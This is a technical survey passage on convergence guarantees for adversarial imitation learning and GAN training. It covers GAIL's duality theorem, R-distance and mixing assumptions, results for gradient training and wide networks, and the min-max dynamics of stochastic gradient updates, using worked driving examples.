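The formula for D* assumes a fixed learner, but a proof that training converges has to account for changes in both models. Goodfellow and colleagues gave such a proof for models of unlimited capacity. Since 2020, other researchers have proved convergence results for gradient updates to the models' weights, mostly by replacing the log loss with an objective that is easier to analyse.

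### The idealised argument

Goodfellow and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that the generator's distribution p_g converges to the data distribution if both models have enough capacity and training follows a two-step procedure. In each round, the discriminator reaches its optimum for the current generator, and then p_g changes to improve the resulting objective.

The proof treats the generator's distribution, p_g, as the variable being optimized. For a fixed discriminator, the objective is an average over samples, so it is linear in p_g. The maximum of these linear functions over all discriminators is a convex function of p_g, and its only minimum is at the data's distribution. The slope calculated with the optimal discriminator D* held fixed is also a slope of this convex function. A generator step against D* is therefore a descent step on the convex function, and Goodfellow and colleagues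 conclude that sufficiently small steps reach its minimum.

Lowering the objective at every step does not guarantee convergence to its minimum. The sequence x = 1 + 1/k, for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., lowers x² at every step but approaches 1 instead of 0. Gradient descent on x² produces this sequence from x = 2 if the step size in round k is 1/(2(k + 1)²), which gives 1/8, 1/18, 1/32, and so on. These steps are too small, so requiring "sufficiently small" steps does not prevent this failure. With a constant step size of 0.1, each round would multiply x by 0.8, and x would converge to 0.

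The usual theorems for convex functions require bounded slopes and step sizes that shrink towards zero but add up to infinity. Here the slope is unbounded wherever the generator almost never produces something that the data contain. Suitable conditions on the step sizes would repair the proof, but the published statement omits them.

A second gap is that the objective is convex in the distribution but generally not in the network's weights. Suppose one weight w sets the learner's probability of an action, and the expert's probability is 0.6. As w increases, the learner's probability rises to 0.4, falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.9. Gradient descent that starts on the first rise stops at 0.4, because a small change to w in either direction makes the match worse. If descent adjusted the probability directly, it would reach 0.6.

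*Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, a survey of the theory (Padala and Gujar, 2018), lists further gaps: the proposition does not establish how much capacity is enough or how many rounds p_g needs to get close to the data distribution, and it does not account for finite data.

Imitation adds a complication because a learner can change its distribution only through its actions. Ho and Ermon use the fact that the achievable occupancy measures form a convex set, so the convexity argument still works for occupancy measures. It does not work for action probabilities. On the road with the verge, the expert swerves 10% of the time and the learner 50%, but the policy whose occupancy measure is halfway between theirs swerves 27% of the time rather than 30%.

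### GAIL's duality theorem

Ho and Ermon's theorem links adversarial imitation to inverse reinforcement learning, here a search for a cost function c under which the expert does better than any other policy, subject to a penalty ψ(c). Reinforcement learning then finds a policy with low cost and high entropy H, a measure of how random its actions are. Ho and Ermon prove that these two stages together give the same policy as the single problem

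minimise over π: −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E),

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the policy and the expert. The function ψ*, the convex conjugate of ψ, is the largest value of Σ c(s, a)(ρ_π(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)) − ψ(c) over all cost functions c.

With no penalty, the solution matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly. If the learner spent too long on the verge, raising the cost of the verge would increase the sum without limit, so the sum is finite only when the two measures are equal. The costs are Lagrange multipliers that enforce the constraint ρ_π = ρ_E. The two formulations are equivalent because the problem is convex in the occupancy measure, and the entropy term makes the solution unique. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and allows every cost function, with a separate value for each state-action pair.

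GAIL comes from a particular choice of ψ. Ho and Ermon construct a penalty for which ψ* equals the highest value, over all functions D between 0 and 1, of

E_expert[log D] + E_learner[log(1 − D)].

This is the negative of the log loss, so the theorem includes a log-loss classifier, but only one that is already optimal among all functions. Up to a constant, the value is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures.

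The theorem identifies the game's solution but does not show that alternating gradient steps find it. The solution also depends on λ, the weight that GAIL gives to entropy. The divergence has zero gradient at the expert's occupancy measure, so any positive λ moves the optimum towards more random behaviour, unless the expert is already as random as possible. With λ = 0, the expert is the only optimum. Ho and Ermon used λ = 0 on every task except Reacher, a simulated robot arm, where 0.001 slightly improved the results.

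They also explain why exact matching would be a poor goal with real recordings. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the recordings, and a learner that matched the recorded frequencies exactly would have to avoid every pair that is missing from them.

### The R-distance

Proofs for gradient training need a way to measure how far the learner is from the expert. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the R-distance for this purpose. Given a class R of reward functions, it is the largest gap in average reward that any member of the class can produce:

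d_R(π_E, π_L) = max over r in R of (E_expert[r(s, a)] − E_learner[r(s, a)]).

If R contains every function with values between −1 and 1, the R-distance is the sum of |p_E − p_L| over all pairs. With equal weights, D* differs from one half by |p_E − p_L| / (2(p_E + p_L)), and the average of this difference over the discriminator's samples is exactly a quarter of the R-distance. For the two drivers, the R-distance is 0.96, so D* differs from one half by 0.24 on average. As this R-distance approaches zero, so does the average difference between D* and one half.

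Chen and colleagues point out that with a smaller class, such as a small neural network or a restricted kernel class (weighted sums of fixed features), the R-distance can be small for policies that differ. Suppose every reward in the class is a multiple of the steering angle. One driver always steers straight, and another steers hard left half the time and hard right the other half. Both have an average angle of zero, so their R-distance is zero, yet a perfect discriminator could tell them apart from a single sample. A richer class detects more differences but needs more data.

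### Why the proofs require mixing

Chen and colleagues average rewards over a policy's stationary distribution, its long-run distribution of states and actions, whereas GAIL uses the discounted occupancy measure. The two distributions are close in the road example. The expert spends 0.909 of its time in the lane under the stationary distribution and 0.917 under the discounted measure with a discount factor of 0.9. For the learner, the figures are 0.667 and 0.690.

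The stationary distribution matters because successive samples from a drive depend on each other. For example, a driver on a two-lane motorway who changes lane on 0.1% of steps spends half the time in each lane in the long run. But about 37% of 1,000-step recordings contain no lane change, so the share of time in the left lane measured from them is 0 or 1 instead of 0.5. 1,000 successive steps estimate this share about as precisely as one independent sample.

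A chain of states mixes if the influence of its starting point fades. Mixing is geometric if that influence shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. On the road, the gap between the probability of being in the lane and its long-run value is multiplied by −q at each step, where q is the probability of swerving. The gap halves at each step for the learner but shrinks by only 0.2% per step on the motorway. With geometric mixing, an average over a long recording approaches the long-run expectation at a known rate.

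Chen and colleagues use this in a theorem about finite recordings. They divide each recording into blocks and show that blocks far enough apart are almost independent. A policy that nearly minimises the R-distance to the recordings then also nearly minimises the R-distance to the expert. The error shrinks as nT/ζ grows, where n is the number of recordings, T is their length and ζ is larger when mixing is slower. For the motorway driver ζ would be around 5,000, so 500 recordings of 1,000 steps would count as about 100 samples.

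The proofs for gradient training need every policy that the learner passes through to mix, since the learner's samples come from those policies. Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, remark that geometric mixing holds for any chain with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. That claim is too broad, because a driver who swerves at every step alternates between lane and verge forever, and the probability of being in the lane at a given step never settles. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, rule this out by requiring that the chain can get from any state to any other and has no fixed cycle. The fraction of time the alternating driver spends in the lane still converges to one half, so geometric mixing is a stronger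 condition than the convergence of averages requires.

Discounting can avoid this problem. As Guan and colleagues explain, the discounted occupancy measure is the stationary distribution of a modified chain that returns to a random starting state with probability 1 − γ after each step. The state after a restart does not depend on earlier states, so each step multiplies the starting point's influence by at most γ, whatever the policy. With γ = 0.99, less than 1% of that influence remains after 460 steps. A simulator can perform these random restarts, but a physical robot may not be able to. Discounting also gives little weight to late behaviour. At the same γ, step 500 has less than 1% of the first step's weight.

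In a task that ends, such as parking a car, the stationary distribution depends on what the simulation does after the end. If it stays in the final state, every driver who eventually parks has the same stationary distribution, with all its weight on that state, so the long-run R-distance between a careful driver and a reckless one who both park is zero. If the task restarts after parking, the stationary distribution is informative again, but it depends on how long each attempt takes. Starting positions make up 1 in 20 steps for a driver who parks in 20 steps and 1 in 200 for a driver who needs 200. The discounted occupancy measure distinguishes the drivers in both cases.

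### Convergence to a stationary point

Chen and colleagues' theorem about gradient training covers a procedure close to the one used in practice, in which each round takes one stochastic gradient step on the reward's weights θ and then one on the policy's weights. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, r(s, a) = θ · g(s, a), where only θ is trainable and its length is at most κ. The objective includes a ridge penalty, (μ/2)‖θ‖², which discourages large weights. With this penalty, the objective for a fixed policy has exactly one best θ and curves down from it in every direction.

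The theorem requires the following.

- The features and the reward are bounded, and the features change smoothly with the state and action.
- The stochastic gradients are correct on average and have bounded variance.
- The expert's chain and the chain of every policy in the learner's class mix geometrically.
- The policy's action probabilities, its stationary distribution and its action values all change smoothly with its weights.
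- Both learning rates are small, and their ratio, policy to reward, is at most μ/(30L + 5). The constant L combines the smoothness of the policy with the speed of mixing.

With μ = 0.3, the value Chen and colleagues used in their experiments, and L = 1, the policy's learning rate can be at most 0.9% of the reward's. Slower mixing increases L and lowers this limit. The condition makes precise an informal warning by Goodfellow and colleagues that training the generator too far without updating the discriminator can make the generator produce nearly the same output every time. But no one running GAIL on a robot knows L, and Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rates in their own experiments.

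Under these conditions, some round among the first N has an expected squared gradient below ε, where N grows as 1/ε. The batches also have to grow as 1/ε, so making ε ten times smaller requires about 100 times as many samples. The theorem does not identify which round this is or guarantee that the gradient is small in the last round.

A small gradient is also weak evidence that the learner is imitating the expert. Suppose a weight w sets the learner's probability of swerving to q = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). The policy gradient then contains the factor q(1 − q). If the learner swerves 99.99% of the time, this factor is about 0.0001, so the gradient almost vanishes even though the expert swerves only 10% of the time. Chen and colleagues correctly describe stationarity as a necessary condition for an optimum.

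Chen and colleagues tested the method on Acrobot, MountainCar and Hopper, three standard simulated control tasks, with 500 expert trajectories per task. To imitate a kernel reward, they froze the first two layers of a network at random values and trained only the last. One reward step per round worked about as well as ten. A fully trained reward network reached slightly higher returns but tended to be unstable and took longer to converge. The results support using single alternating steps, but they do not test the theorem directly, because the experiment measured returns instead of gradients and updated the policy with proximal policy optimization, which the theorem does not cover. All three tasks also end, while the theorem concerns behaviour that continues forever.

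Zeng and colleagues reach a similar guarantee with the speeds reversed. Their policy adapts quickly to the current reward, while the reward changes slowly to make the recorded actions more likely. With a nonlinear reward the method converges to a stationary point, and with a linear reward that point is globally optimal. A slowly changing reward does not follow the changing learner as D* does, so learning rates that help the learner converge can be wrong for keeping a discriminator accurate.

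### Very wide networks

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) prove in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* that training converges to a global optimum when the policy and the reward are both neural networks. Each network has two layers and m hidden units, and training keeps the weights within a fixed distance of their random starting values. When m is very large, each weight moves so little that the output is almost linear in the weights. The reward then behaves much like Chen and colleagues' sum of fixed features, and the non-convex problem becomes nearly convex.

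The policy update is a natural policy gradient step, which rescales the gradient according to how strongly each weight change affects the action probabilities. After T rounds, the expected R-distance between the expert and the method's output is at most a constant divided by √T, plus errors from the reward penalty, the sampling noise and the limited width. For the width error to shrink at least as fast as 1/√T, the width m has to grow as T⁶. Halving the main error therefore takes four times as many rounds and a network 4,096 times as wide. Ignoring constants, 100 rounds would require about 10¹² hidden units. The theorem shows that neural networks can in principle reach the optimum, but it does not cover networks of practical size.

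Zhang and colleagues also assume that the environment's transition probabilities have a particular form, close to linear in certain random features, and that the density ratios between expert and learner stay bounded in a mean-square sense throughout training. The ratio requirement is easy to meet on the road, where the relevant quantity is 1.4. The ratio can be much larger on a route with ten junctions where an untrained learner picks the right exit half the time at each. The expert always reaches the last stretch, but the learner reaches it in about one attempt in 1,000, and the ratio there doubles with every extra junction. It stays finite, but the constants in the theorem grow with it.

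The method outputs a mixture of the policies from all T rounds, which picks one at random before each run and follows it to the end. The mixture can match the expert even if none of its members does. On the road, suppose the learner never swerves in half of the rounds and swerves 22% of the time in the other half. The average of the two occupancy measures is exactly that of the expert, who swerves 10% of the time. The mixture would then have an R-distance of zero, even though the learner kept switching between two wrong policies during training and D* never became 0.5. A user who keeps only the final policy, as is common, does not get this guarantee.

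### Global convergence for four policy updates

Guan and colleagues drop the requirement of very wide networks and allow nonlinear rewards. They mainly assume that, for any fixed policy, the objective is strongly concave in the reward's parameters, meaning it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount μ in every direction. There is therefore one best reward, and gradient steps approach it quickly. Each round updates the reward with K gradient steps and then the policy with one, where K grows only as log(1/ε). Unlike the proofs by Chen and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, theirs allows for samples from a single long run, whose correlation adds an error that shrinks as the batches grow.

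The table gives their results for an error of ε after T rounds, leaving out constants, logarithms and powers of 1 − γ.

| Policy update | Form of the policy | Error after T rounds | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected policy gradient | A table of action probabilities | 1/√T | 1/ε⁴ |
| Frank–Wolfe policy gradient | A table | 1/√T | 1/ε⁴ |
| Trust region policy optimization | A table | 1/√T | 1/ε³ |
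| The same with an entropy term | A table | 1/T | 1/ε² |
| Natural policy gradient | Any sufficiently smooth function | 1/√T, plus a fixed error | 1/ε⁴ |

Storing the policy as a table of probabilities makes global convergence possible through a property called gradient dominance, which bounds the distance from the optimal value by the best rate of improvement in any permitted direction. If no permitted direction improves the objective, the policy is globally optimal. The learner that swerves 99.99% of the time no longer gets stuck, because the table stores q itself and the factor q(1 − q) disappears from the gradient. For the natural policy gradient, the fixed error depends on how well the policy's gradients can represent the relative values of actions. The tabular trust region method multiplies each stored probability by an exponential of the action's estimated value, whereas GAIL's version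 updates network weights.

Guan and colleagues point out that a strongly convex penalty ψ on the reward's parameters can provide the strong concavity. For a neural reward, the penalty has to outweigh any upward curvature of the reward gap. If the gradient of the reward changes at a rate of at most L_r, that curvature can be as large as 2L_r/(1 − γ), or 200L_r with γ = 0.99. But the theorem guarantees only that the learner falls short of the expert by at most ε plus the largest value of ψ. A penalty strong enough to satisfy the theorem can therefore make the guarantee too loose to be useful.

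Their result also gives a stronger guarantee about the policies seen during training than Zhang and colleagues' does. It bounds the average gap across rounds, with the worst reward chosen separately for each round's policy. A learner that switched between never swerving and swerving 22% of the time would have a large gap in every round, so the theorem rules out such switching in the long run. The proof still assumes new expert samples for every reward step, while most users have a fixed set of recordings.

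Guan and colleagues report that Cai, Hong and colleagues proved in 2019 that alternating gradient steps bring both players to the unique saddle point if the environment is linear, the costs are quadratic and the reward class is linear. Chen and colleagues consider these assumptions very restrictive.

### Guarantees for general function classes

More recently, researchers have proved how many demonstrations and trials are enough for almost any class of functions. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) give such a result in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* for an algorithm with three steps per round.

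1. Run the current policy once and record the trajectory.
2. Choose the next reward with a no-regret algorithm. Such an algorithm does almost as well over many rounds, on average, as the best single reward chosen in hindsight.
3. Find all models of the environment that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. Choose the policy and model that together promise the highest reward.

The number of demonstrations needed for an error of ε grows as σ_E² log|R|/ε², where |R| measures the size of the reward class and σ_E² is the variance of the expert's total reward. The number of trials also grows as 1/ε². Li and colleagues prove that any imitation method needs at least on the order of σ_E²/ε² demonstrations in the worst case, so halving the error can take four times as many. When the environment and all the policies are deterministic, the number of demonstrations grows only as 1/ε.

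Whether adversarial imitation does better than behavioural cloning depends on the problem. For an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, in an environment with random transitions, Li and colleagues report that the number of demonstrations needed is proportional to 1/ε for cloning and 1/ε² for their own method. They attribute the gap to the fact that cloning only has to match actions, while adversarial imitation has to match state frequencies, which also depend on chance events in the environment. Adversarial imitation has the advantage when the reward class is much simpler than the policy class.

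These results do not need very wide networks or geometric mixing, since every attempt has a fixed length. They assume realizability, meaning that the true reward, the true environment and the optimal policy all belong to the classes that the algorithm searches. Step 3 also assumes an exact search over policies and models, which is a hard non-convex problem for neural networks. In practice, Li and colleagues suggest training several models of the environment instead. The guarantee again applies to a random mixture of all the policies.

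According to Li and colleagues, OPT-AIL, a 2024 method by Xu and colleagues, already had a guarantee for general function classes, but with a larger number of trials in the bound. They also report that *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024), which covers learners that reuse old samples, applies to problems small enough for a table. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats tasks that never end and recordings that contain only features of the expert's behaviour. Its proof splits the learner's total shortfall into the policy's mistakes under the chosen rewards and the mistakes of the reward algorithm, which takes gradient steps on a linear loss. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) derives faster rates from regularisation.

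### Whether these discriminators estimate a probability

In most of these theorems, the "discriminator" is a reward score trained to be high on average for the expert and low for the learner. Chen and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all train it on the difference between the two averages, without a log loss or sigmoid. Their results therefore do not show that a classifier converges to a probability, even when every assumption holds.

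The two targets give different values for the same behaviour. If Chen and colleagues' reward has a separate feature for each state-action pair and μ = 1, the best score is p_E − p_L, with the sign chosen so that expert behaviour scores higher. Using the two drivers' long-run frequencies, the scores are 0.48 for keeping straight and −0.24 each for swerving and steering back. A log-loss classifier would output 0.71, 0.21 and 0.21. The scores cannot be converted into these probabilities without knowing how common each pair is. If the expert produces one pair with frequency 0.2 and another with frequency 0.002, and the learner produces each half as often, D* is 2/3 for both pairs, but their scores are 0.1 and 0.001.

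Guan and colleagues' framework is more flexible because it leaves the penalty ψ open. Ho and Ermon's construction turns the difference of average rewards into the log loss if the reward is −log(1 − D) and the penalty is the expert's average of −log D − log(1 − D). If the discriminator has a separate entry for each state-action pair, the resulting objective is strongly concave when the expert visits every pair and D stays within fixed limits, such as 0.01 and 0.99. If D* also lies within those limits, the K reward steps would bring D close to D* before every policy step.

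Guan and colleagues do not work out this case. Their proof would need a small extension to cover it, because this penalty depends on the expert's distribution, which training can only estimate from samples. The extended result would still be the closest of these results to the claim that the discriminator converges to the right probability. The curvature for each pair is p_E(1 − D)/D², which can be as low as 0.00001 for a pair that makes up one in 1,000 expert samples. The theorem then requires extremely small steps. If the expert never visits a pair, the curvature there is zero and the theorem's condition fails.

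The table compares the main results by what a user could check before relying on them.

| Theorem | What converges | Log-loss classifier? | Assumptions a user can check | Assumptions a user usually cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues, Proposition 2 | The generator's distribution | Yes, optimal in every round | None in real training; both models are finite | Whether finite networks come close enough to the ideal |
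| Ho and Ermon, duality | Nothing; it identifies the optimum | Yes, optimal over all functions | Finite states and actions; the entropy weight | Whether training reaches the optimum |
| Chen and colleagues, gradient training | The gradient, in some round | No | Fixed features; ridge penalty; bounded reward | Mixing for every policy; the limit on the learning-rate ratio |
| Zhang and colleagues | The R-distance of a mixture of policies | No | Network width; distance of the weights from their start | Bounded density ratios; the form of the environment |
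| Guan and colleagues | The average gap over all rounds | Not as stated; possible for a table | Tabular policy; penalty; random restarts, which ensure mixing | Strong concavity for a neural reward |
| Li and colleagues | The largest reward gap of a mixture of policies | No | Fixed task length; bounded total reward | Realizability; exact search over policies and models |

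## What stochastic gradient training settles into

In practice, GAIL's discriminator takes noisy gradient steps on the log loss, a case most of the convergence theorems don't cover. Their long-run behavior depends on how the step size changes over time and on whether the learner is changing too.

### A fixed learner and shrinking steps

With a fixed learner, training the discriminator is ordinary minimisation. Robbins and Monro's conditions for convergence require the step sizes to have an infinite sum, as in the theorems for convex functions, and their squares to have a finite sum. Step sizes of 1/n satisfy both conditions. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second, and the sampling noise never dies away.

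The log loss is a convex function of the score. If the discriminator has a separate score for each state-action pair, or computes its score as a weighted sum of fixed features, the loss is also convex in the weights. Steps that meet the conditions then bring the weights to the minimum, if there is a finite one. With a separate score for each pair, the discriminator at this minimum is D*.

Convergence can still be slow. For a single score whose correct output is D* = 1/2, steps of 1/n shrink the initial error only as fast as n^(−1/4), so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many steps. Steps of 4/n shrink it as 1/n and leave a random error in the score of about 2/√n, which is 0.02 after 10,000 samples.

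A network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the guarantee is weaker than for a convex loss. *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) summarises theory showing that, in minimisation problems, stochastic gradient descent converges to stationary points and avoids strict saddle points, from which the loss decreases in some direction. Training may therefore stop at a local minimum where D differs from D*.

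### Constant steps

With a constant step size, the weights keep moving, but their distribution can settle into the invariant distribution of the training process. If the weights follow this distribution at one step, they also follow it at the next.

The single score z with D* = 1/2 shows how wide this distribution is. Near the optimum, the expected gradient is z/4, because the log loss has curvature D*(1 − D*) = 1/4 there. The gradient from any one sample is −1/2 or +1/2, so the noise variance is also 1/4. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the deviation from zero by 1 − 0.1/4 = 0.975 and adds a variance of 0.1² × 1/4 = 0.0025. The long-run variance v satisfies

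v = 0.975² · v + 0.0025,

so v is about 0.05 and the standard deviation of the score is about 0.22. The output D moves a quarter as much as the score, so its standard deviation is about 0.06. About a third of the time, a fully trained discriminator outputs less than 0.44 or more than 0.56 for a pair whose correct value is 0.5.

For small steps, the variance of the score is roughly η/(2B), where B is the number of samples of this pair averaged in each step. This variance does not depend on D*, because the curvature and the noise variance are always equal. A step ten times smaller cuts the standard deviation of D to about 0.02, but halving an error in the score then takes about 277 steps instead of 27. If the pair makes up one in 1,000 samples and has its own score, 27 updates take about 27,000 samples. Averaging D over many late steps removes most of the noise in D without slowing training.

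### Why Adam's usual settings fail the conditions

Adam's default step size of 0.001 never shrinks, so the squares of the steps add up to infinity. Near the optimum, Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, which is 0.5 in the example, so the default acts roughly like a plain gradient step of 0.002 and leaves a standard deviation of about 0.03 in the score. Averaging 100 samples per step would reduce that standard deviation by a factor of ten with plain gradient steps, but only by about three with Adam, because Adam divides less noisy gradients by a smaller number.

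Halving the step size at regular intervals fails the opposite condition, that the steps add up to infinity. *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) starts at 0.001 and halves the step every 100,000 updates, so the steps add up to 100 + 50 + 25 + ... = 200. After a million updates, the remaining steps add up to only about 0.2. Adam moves each weight by roughly one step size at most, so by then the weights have almost stopped, whether or not the gradient is zero. Weights that level off under such a schedule are not evidence that training has found a stationary point.

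A schedule such as 0.001/(1 + n/100,000) starts at the same size and meets both conditions. Even with this schedule, Adam lacks the classical guarantee, which covers plain stochastic gradient steps.

### Two players and the game xy

Once the learner moves as well, there is no longer a single loss that both networks reduce. The simplest example is the game f = xy, where the learner adjusts x to lower f and the discriminator adjusts y to raise it. At (0, 0) neither can improve by moving alone. If both take a gradient step at the same time,

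x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx.

Each step is at right angles to the line from the origin, so by Pythagoras's theorem it multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step and doubles after about 139 steps, a little over two turns around the origin. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, use this game to show that gradient steps can move away from a point that is optimal for both players.

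Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but never reverse it. If the steps satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, the total growth is finite, and the path approaches a circle whose size depends on the starting point. GAIL instead updates its networks in turn. If y's step uses the new x, x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, so the path follows an ellipse forever. The average position can be close to the solution even though no single position is.

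### Stable points that are not equilibria

Daskalakis and Panageas study where simultaneous gradient steps can end up in general, by comparing the stable points of the updates with local min-max points, where neither player can gain by making a small move alone. They prove that, with small steps and exact gradients, a local min-max point is stable if the linearised motion around it has no purely rotating part. The game xy does not meet this condition because its motion is purely rotational. They also prove that the steps converge to an unstable point only from a set of starting positions with zero volume.

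The converse fails, because a stable point need not be a local min-max point. Their example is

f(x, y) = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy.

At (0, 0) the learner can lower f by moving x in either direction while y stays at 0, yet small gradient steps from nearby return to (0, 0) because the discriminator responds. Its best choice for a given x is y = 0.6x, which gives f = 0.055x², so any move by the learner raises f once the discriminator has responded. If training stops at (0, 0), the learner has made its best choice against a discriminator that always responds, which is what the usual argument for adversarial imitation requires.

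Other stable points are clearly bad. An optimistic gradient step doubles the current gradient and subtracts the previous one, which stops the outward spiral that ordinary steps produce in the game xy. Daskalakis and Panageas prove that every point that is stable under ordinary steps is also stable under optimistic steps, and that optimistic steps add new stable points. One of the new points is (0, 0) in the game x²/2 + y²/2 + 4xy, where the discriminator could gain by moving any distance in either direction.

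One test used a random polynomial in ten variables with a planted local min-max point, and 10,000 random starts. Ordinary gradient steps reached that point from 79.3% of the starts, and optimistic steps reached it from 87%.

### Cycles that attract the training

Hsieh and colleagues prove that training can also converge to a set that contains no stationary point at all. They add a small term to the earlier game:

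f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4).

Near the origin, the new term pushes the discriminator away from y = 0. At larger distances, the y⁴ term pushes it back. The two effects balance on a closed path that is nearly a circle of radius √(4/3), about 1.15, and paths from both inside and outside approach it. The gradient is not zero anywhere on this path.

With suitably shrinking steps, the result covers simultaneous updates, alternating updates, several discriminator steps per generator step, and optimistic and extra-gradient steps. An extra-gradient method takes a trial step and then updates using the gradient found there. It solves the exact game xy, but adding the small term is enough to trap it. In simulations, constant steps also led to the cycles, and Adam failed to solve the game too.

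In a second game, a good solution near (0.08, 0.4) is stable, but an unstable cycle surrounds it and a stable cycle lies further out. Paths that start outside the unstable cycle move away from the solution, and gradient noise can push a path out of the small region inside that cycle, where it would otherwise converge. Averaging the weights over time does not reliably fix this, because in the simulations the average sometimes settled at a point that was not stationary.

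Hsieh and colleagues constructed these two-variable games to exhibit such cycles, and they leave open whether the cycles occur in large generative adversarial networks. The first game also needs a discriminator whose objective curves upwards near y = 0. The log loss is convex in a table of scores, so it cannot produce this curvature there, but it can as a function of a network's weights.

### Games with no equilibrium to find

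If the generator can reproduce the data exactly, the game has a Nash equilibrium, which here is the same thing as a saddle point. With the log loss, the generator matches the data at this equilibrium and D is 1/2 everywhere. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) prove in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that an equilibrium may not exist if the generator cannot reproduce the data exactly.

Driving can illustrate one case of their theorem. Suppose the expert's steering angles follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The learner can choose any mean, but its standard deviation can be at most 1 degree, so its closest match has mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 degree. Against this learner, the optimal discriminator outputs 0.33 for driving straight ahead and 0.69 for steering 2 degrees to either side. The learner therefore gains by steering consistently to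 one side. When it does, the discriminator lowers its output for that side, and the learner gains by moving back. A policy with a fixed or capped amount of randomness could face this problem whenever the expert is more variable.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also give cases where an equilibrium exists even though the generator cannot match the data. These cases use Wasserstein objectives, which compare average scores instead of using the log loss.

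They then trained three standard kinds of generative adversarial network on two image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of faces, for 200,000 generator updates each. Next they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 updates. If the networks had been at an equilibrium, the generator's objective could not have improved. In all six cases it improved rapidly and the images lost their quality completely. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, proves that the best generator against a fixed continuous discriminator produces only the samples that the discriminator scores highest, which helps explain the loss of quality.

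Anyone training GAIL can run the same test, but a failure needs careful interpretation. In Daskalakis and Panageas's first example, the learner would also move away if the discriminator stopped responding. Noise alone can also cause a failure. If two actions should both have an output of 0.5 and the frozen discriminator gives them 0.56 and 0.44, the learner can lower its average log(1 − D) from −0.70 to −0.82 by always taking the first.

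### How the log loss can damp the spiral

The game xy leaves out something that the log loss often supplies. Take a task with one state and two actions, and an expert who takes each action half the time. The learner takes the first action with probability 1/2 + x. The discriminator gives the first action a score of z and the second a score of −z. For small x and z, simultaneous gradient steps on GAIL's objective without entropy are

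x ← x + ηz and z ← z − η(x + z/2).

Without the term z/2, this would be the game xy with one sign reversed. The term damps the motion and comes from the curvature of the log loss, which penalises a confident discriminator when expert and learner samples look alike. With η = 0.1, the distance from the solution shrinks by about 2% per step instead of growing by 0.5%, and the path spirals inwards to x = 0 and D = 1/2. With η above 0.5, the path would still spiral outwards.

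Hsieh and colleagues also show that training converges with high probability to a stationary point where every eigenvalue of the linearised training dynamics has a negative real part, if it starts close enough and uses small, suitably shrinking steps. In the two-action task the eigenvalues are −0.25 ± 0.97i, so the eigenvalue condition holds.

Nagarajan and Kolter proved this kind of local stability for generative adversarial networks in 2017. Their proof requires, among other conditions, that the generator matches the data at the equilibrium, that both networks' objectives have enough curvature there, and that nearby generators produce samples in the same region as the data.

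The last of these conditions matters for imitation because many experts are deterministic controllers. Suppose the expert always steers at angle 0, the learner always steers at angle θ, and the discriminator's score is ψ times the angle. At θ = 0 every sample scores zero whatever ψ is, so the log loss has no curvature in ψ and the friction disappears. Near the solution, the objective is approximately a constant minus ψθ/2, which has the same form as the game xy. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin used an example of this form in 2018 to show that unregularised training may not converge even when it starts close to the solution. The gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to its input is ψ in this example, and penalising that gradient restores the friction.

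### Training the discriminator faster

A larger step size for the discriminator also reduces the oscillation. In the two-action task, the path stops circling once the discriminator's step is at least 16 times the learner's, provided both steps are small. The score then stays close to −2x, its optimal value for the current learner, and the learner moves steadily towards the expert. This is the case described by the usual argument, where D tracks D*.

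Heusel and colleagues applied this idea, called two-timescale training, to generative adversarial networks in 2017. In the underlying theory, both step sizes shrink, but the generator's shrinks faster, so the generator becomes almost fixed relative to the discriminator. The theory requires the discriminator to have, for each nearby generator, a stable optimum that its training can reach. The game xy has no such optimum, since the discriminator can raise f without limit whenever x is not zero, so a larger discriminator step doesn't help there. Two-timescale training also does not remove a network's other local optima.

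### A case where D reaches one half

Most of these positive results are local, meaning that training must start near a solution. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2021) proves convergence from much further away. It covers games that are convex for one player and concave for the other as functions of the networks' outputs, but not of their weights. If the game is strictly convex for the first player or strictly concave for the second, the outputs converge to a solution of the game between outputs.

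The main example is the original generative adversarial network on a finite set of possible samples. Each generator probability and each discriminator output is the sigmoid of its own weight, and an extra variable makes the probabilities sum to 1. With the log loss as the objective, training converges to the only equilibrium, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every sample. The distance to this equilibrium can rise during training, but another quantity, which accounts for how strongly each weight affects its output, never rises.

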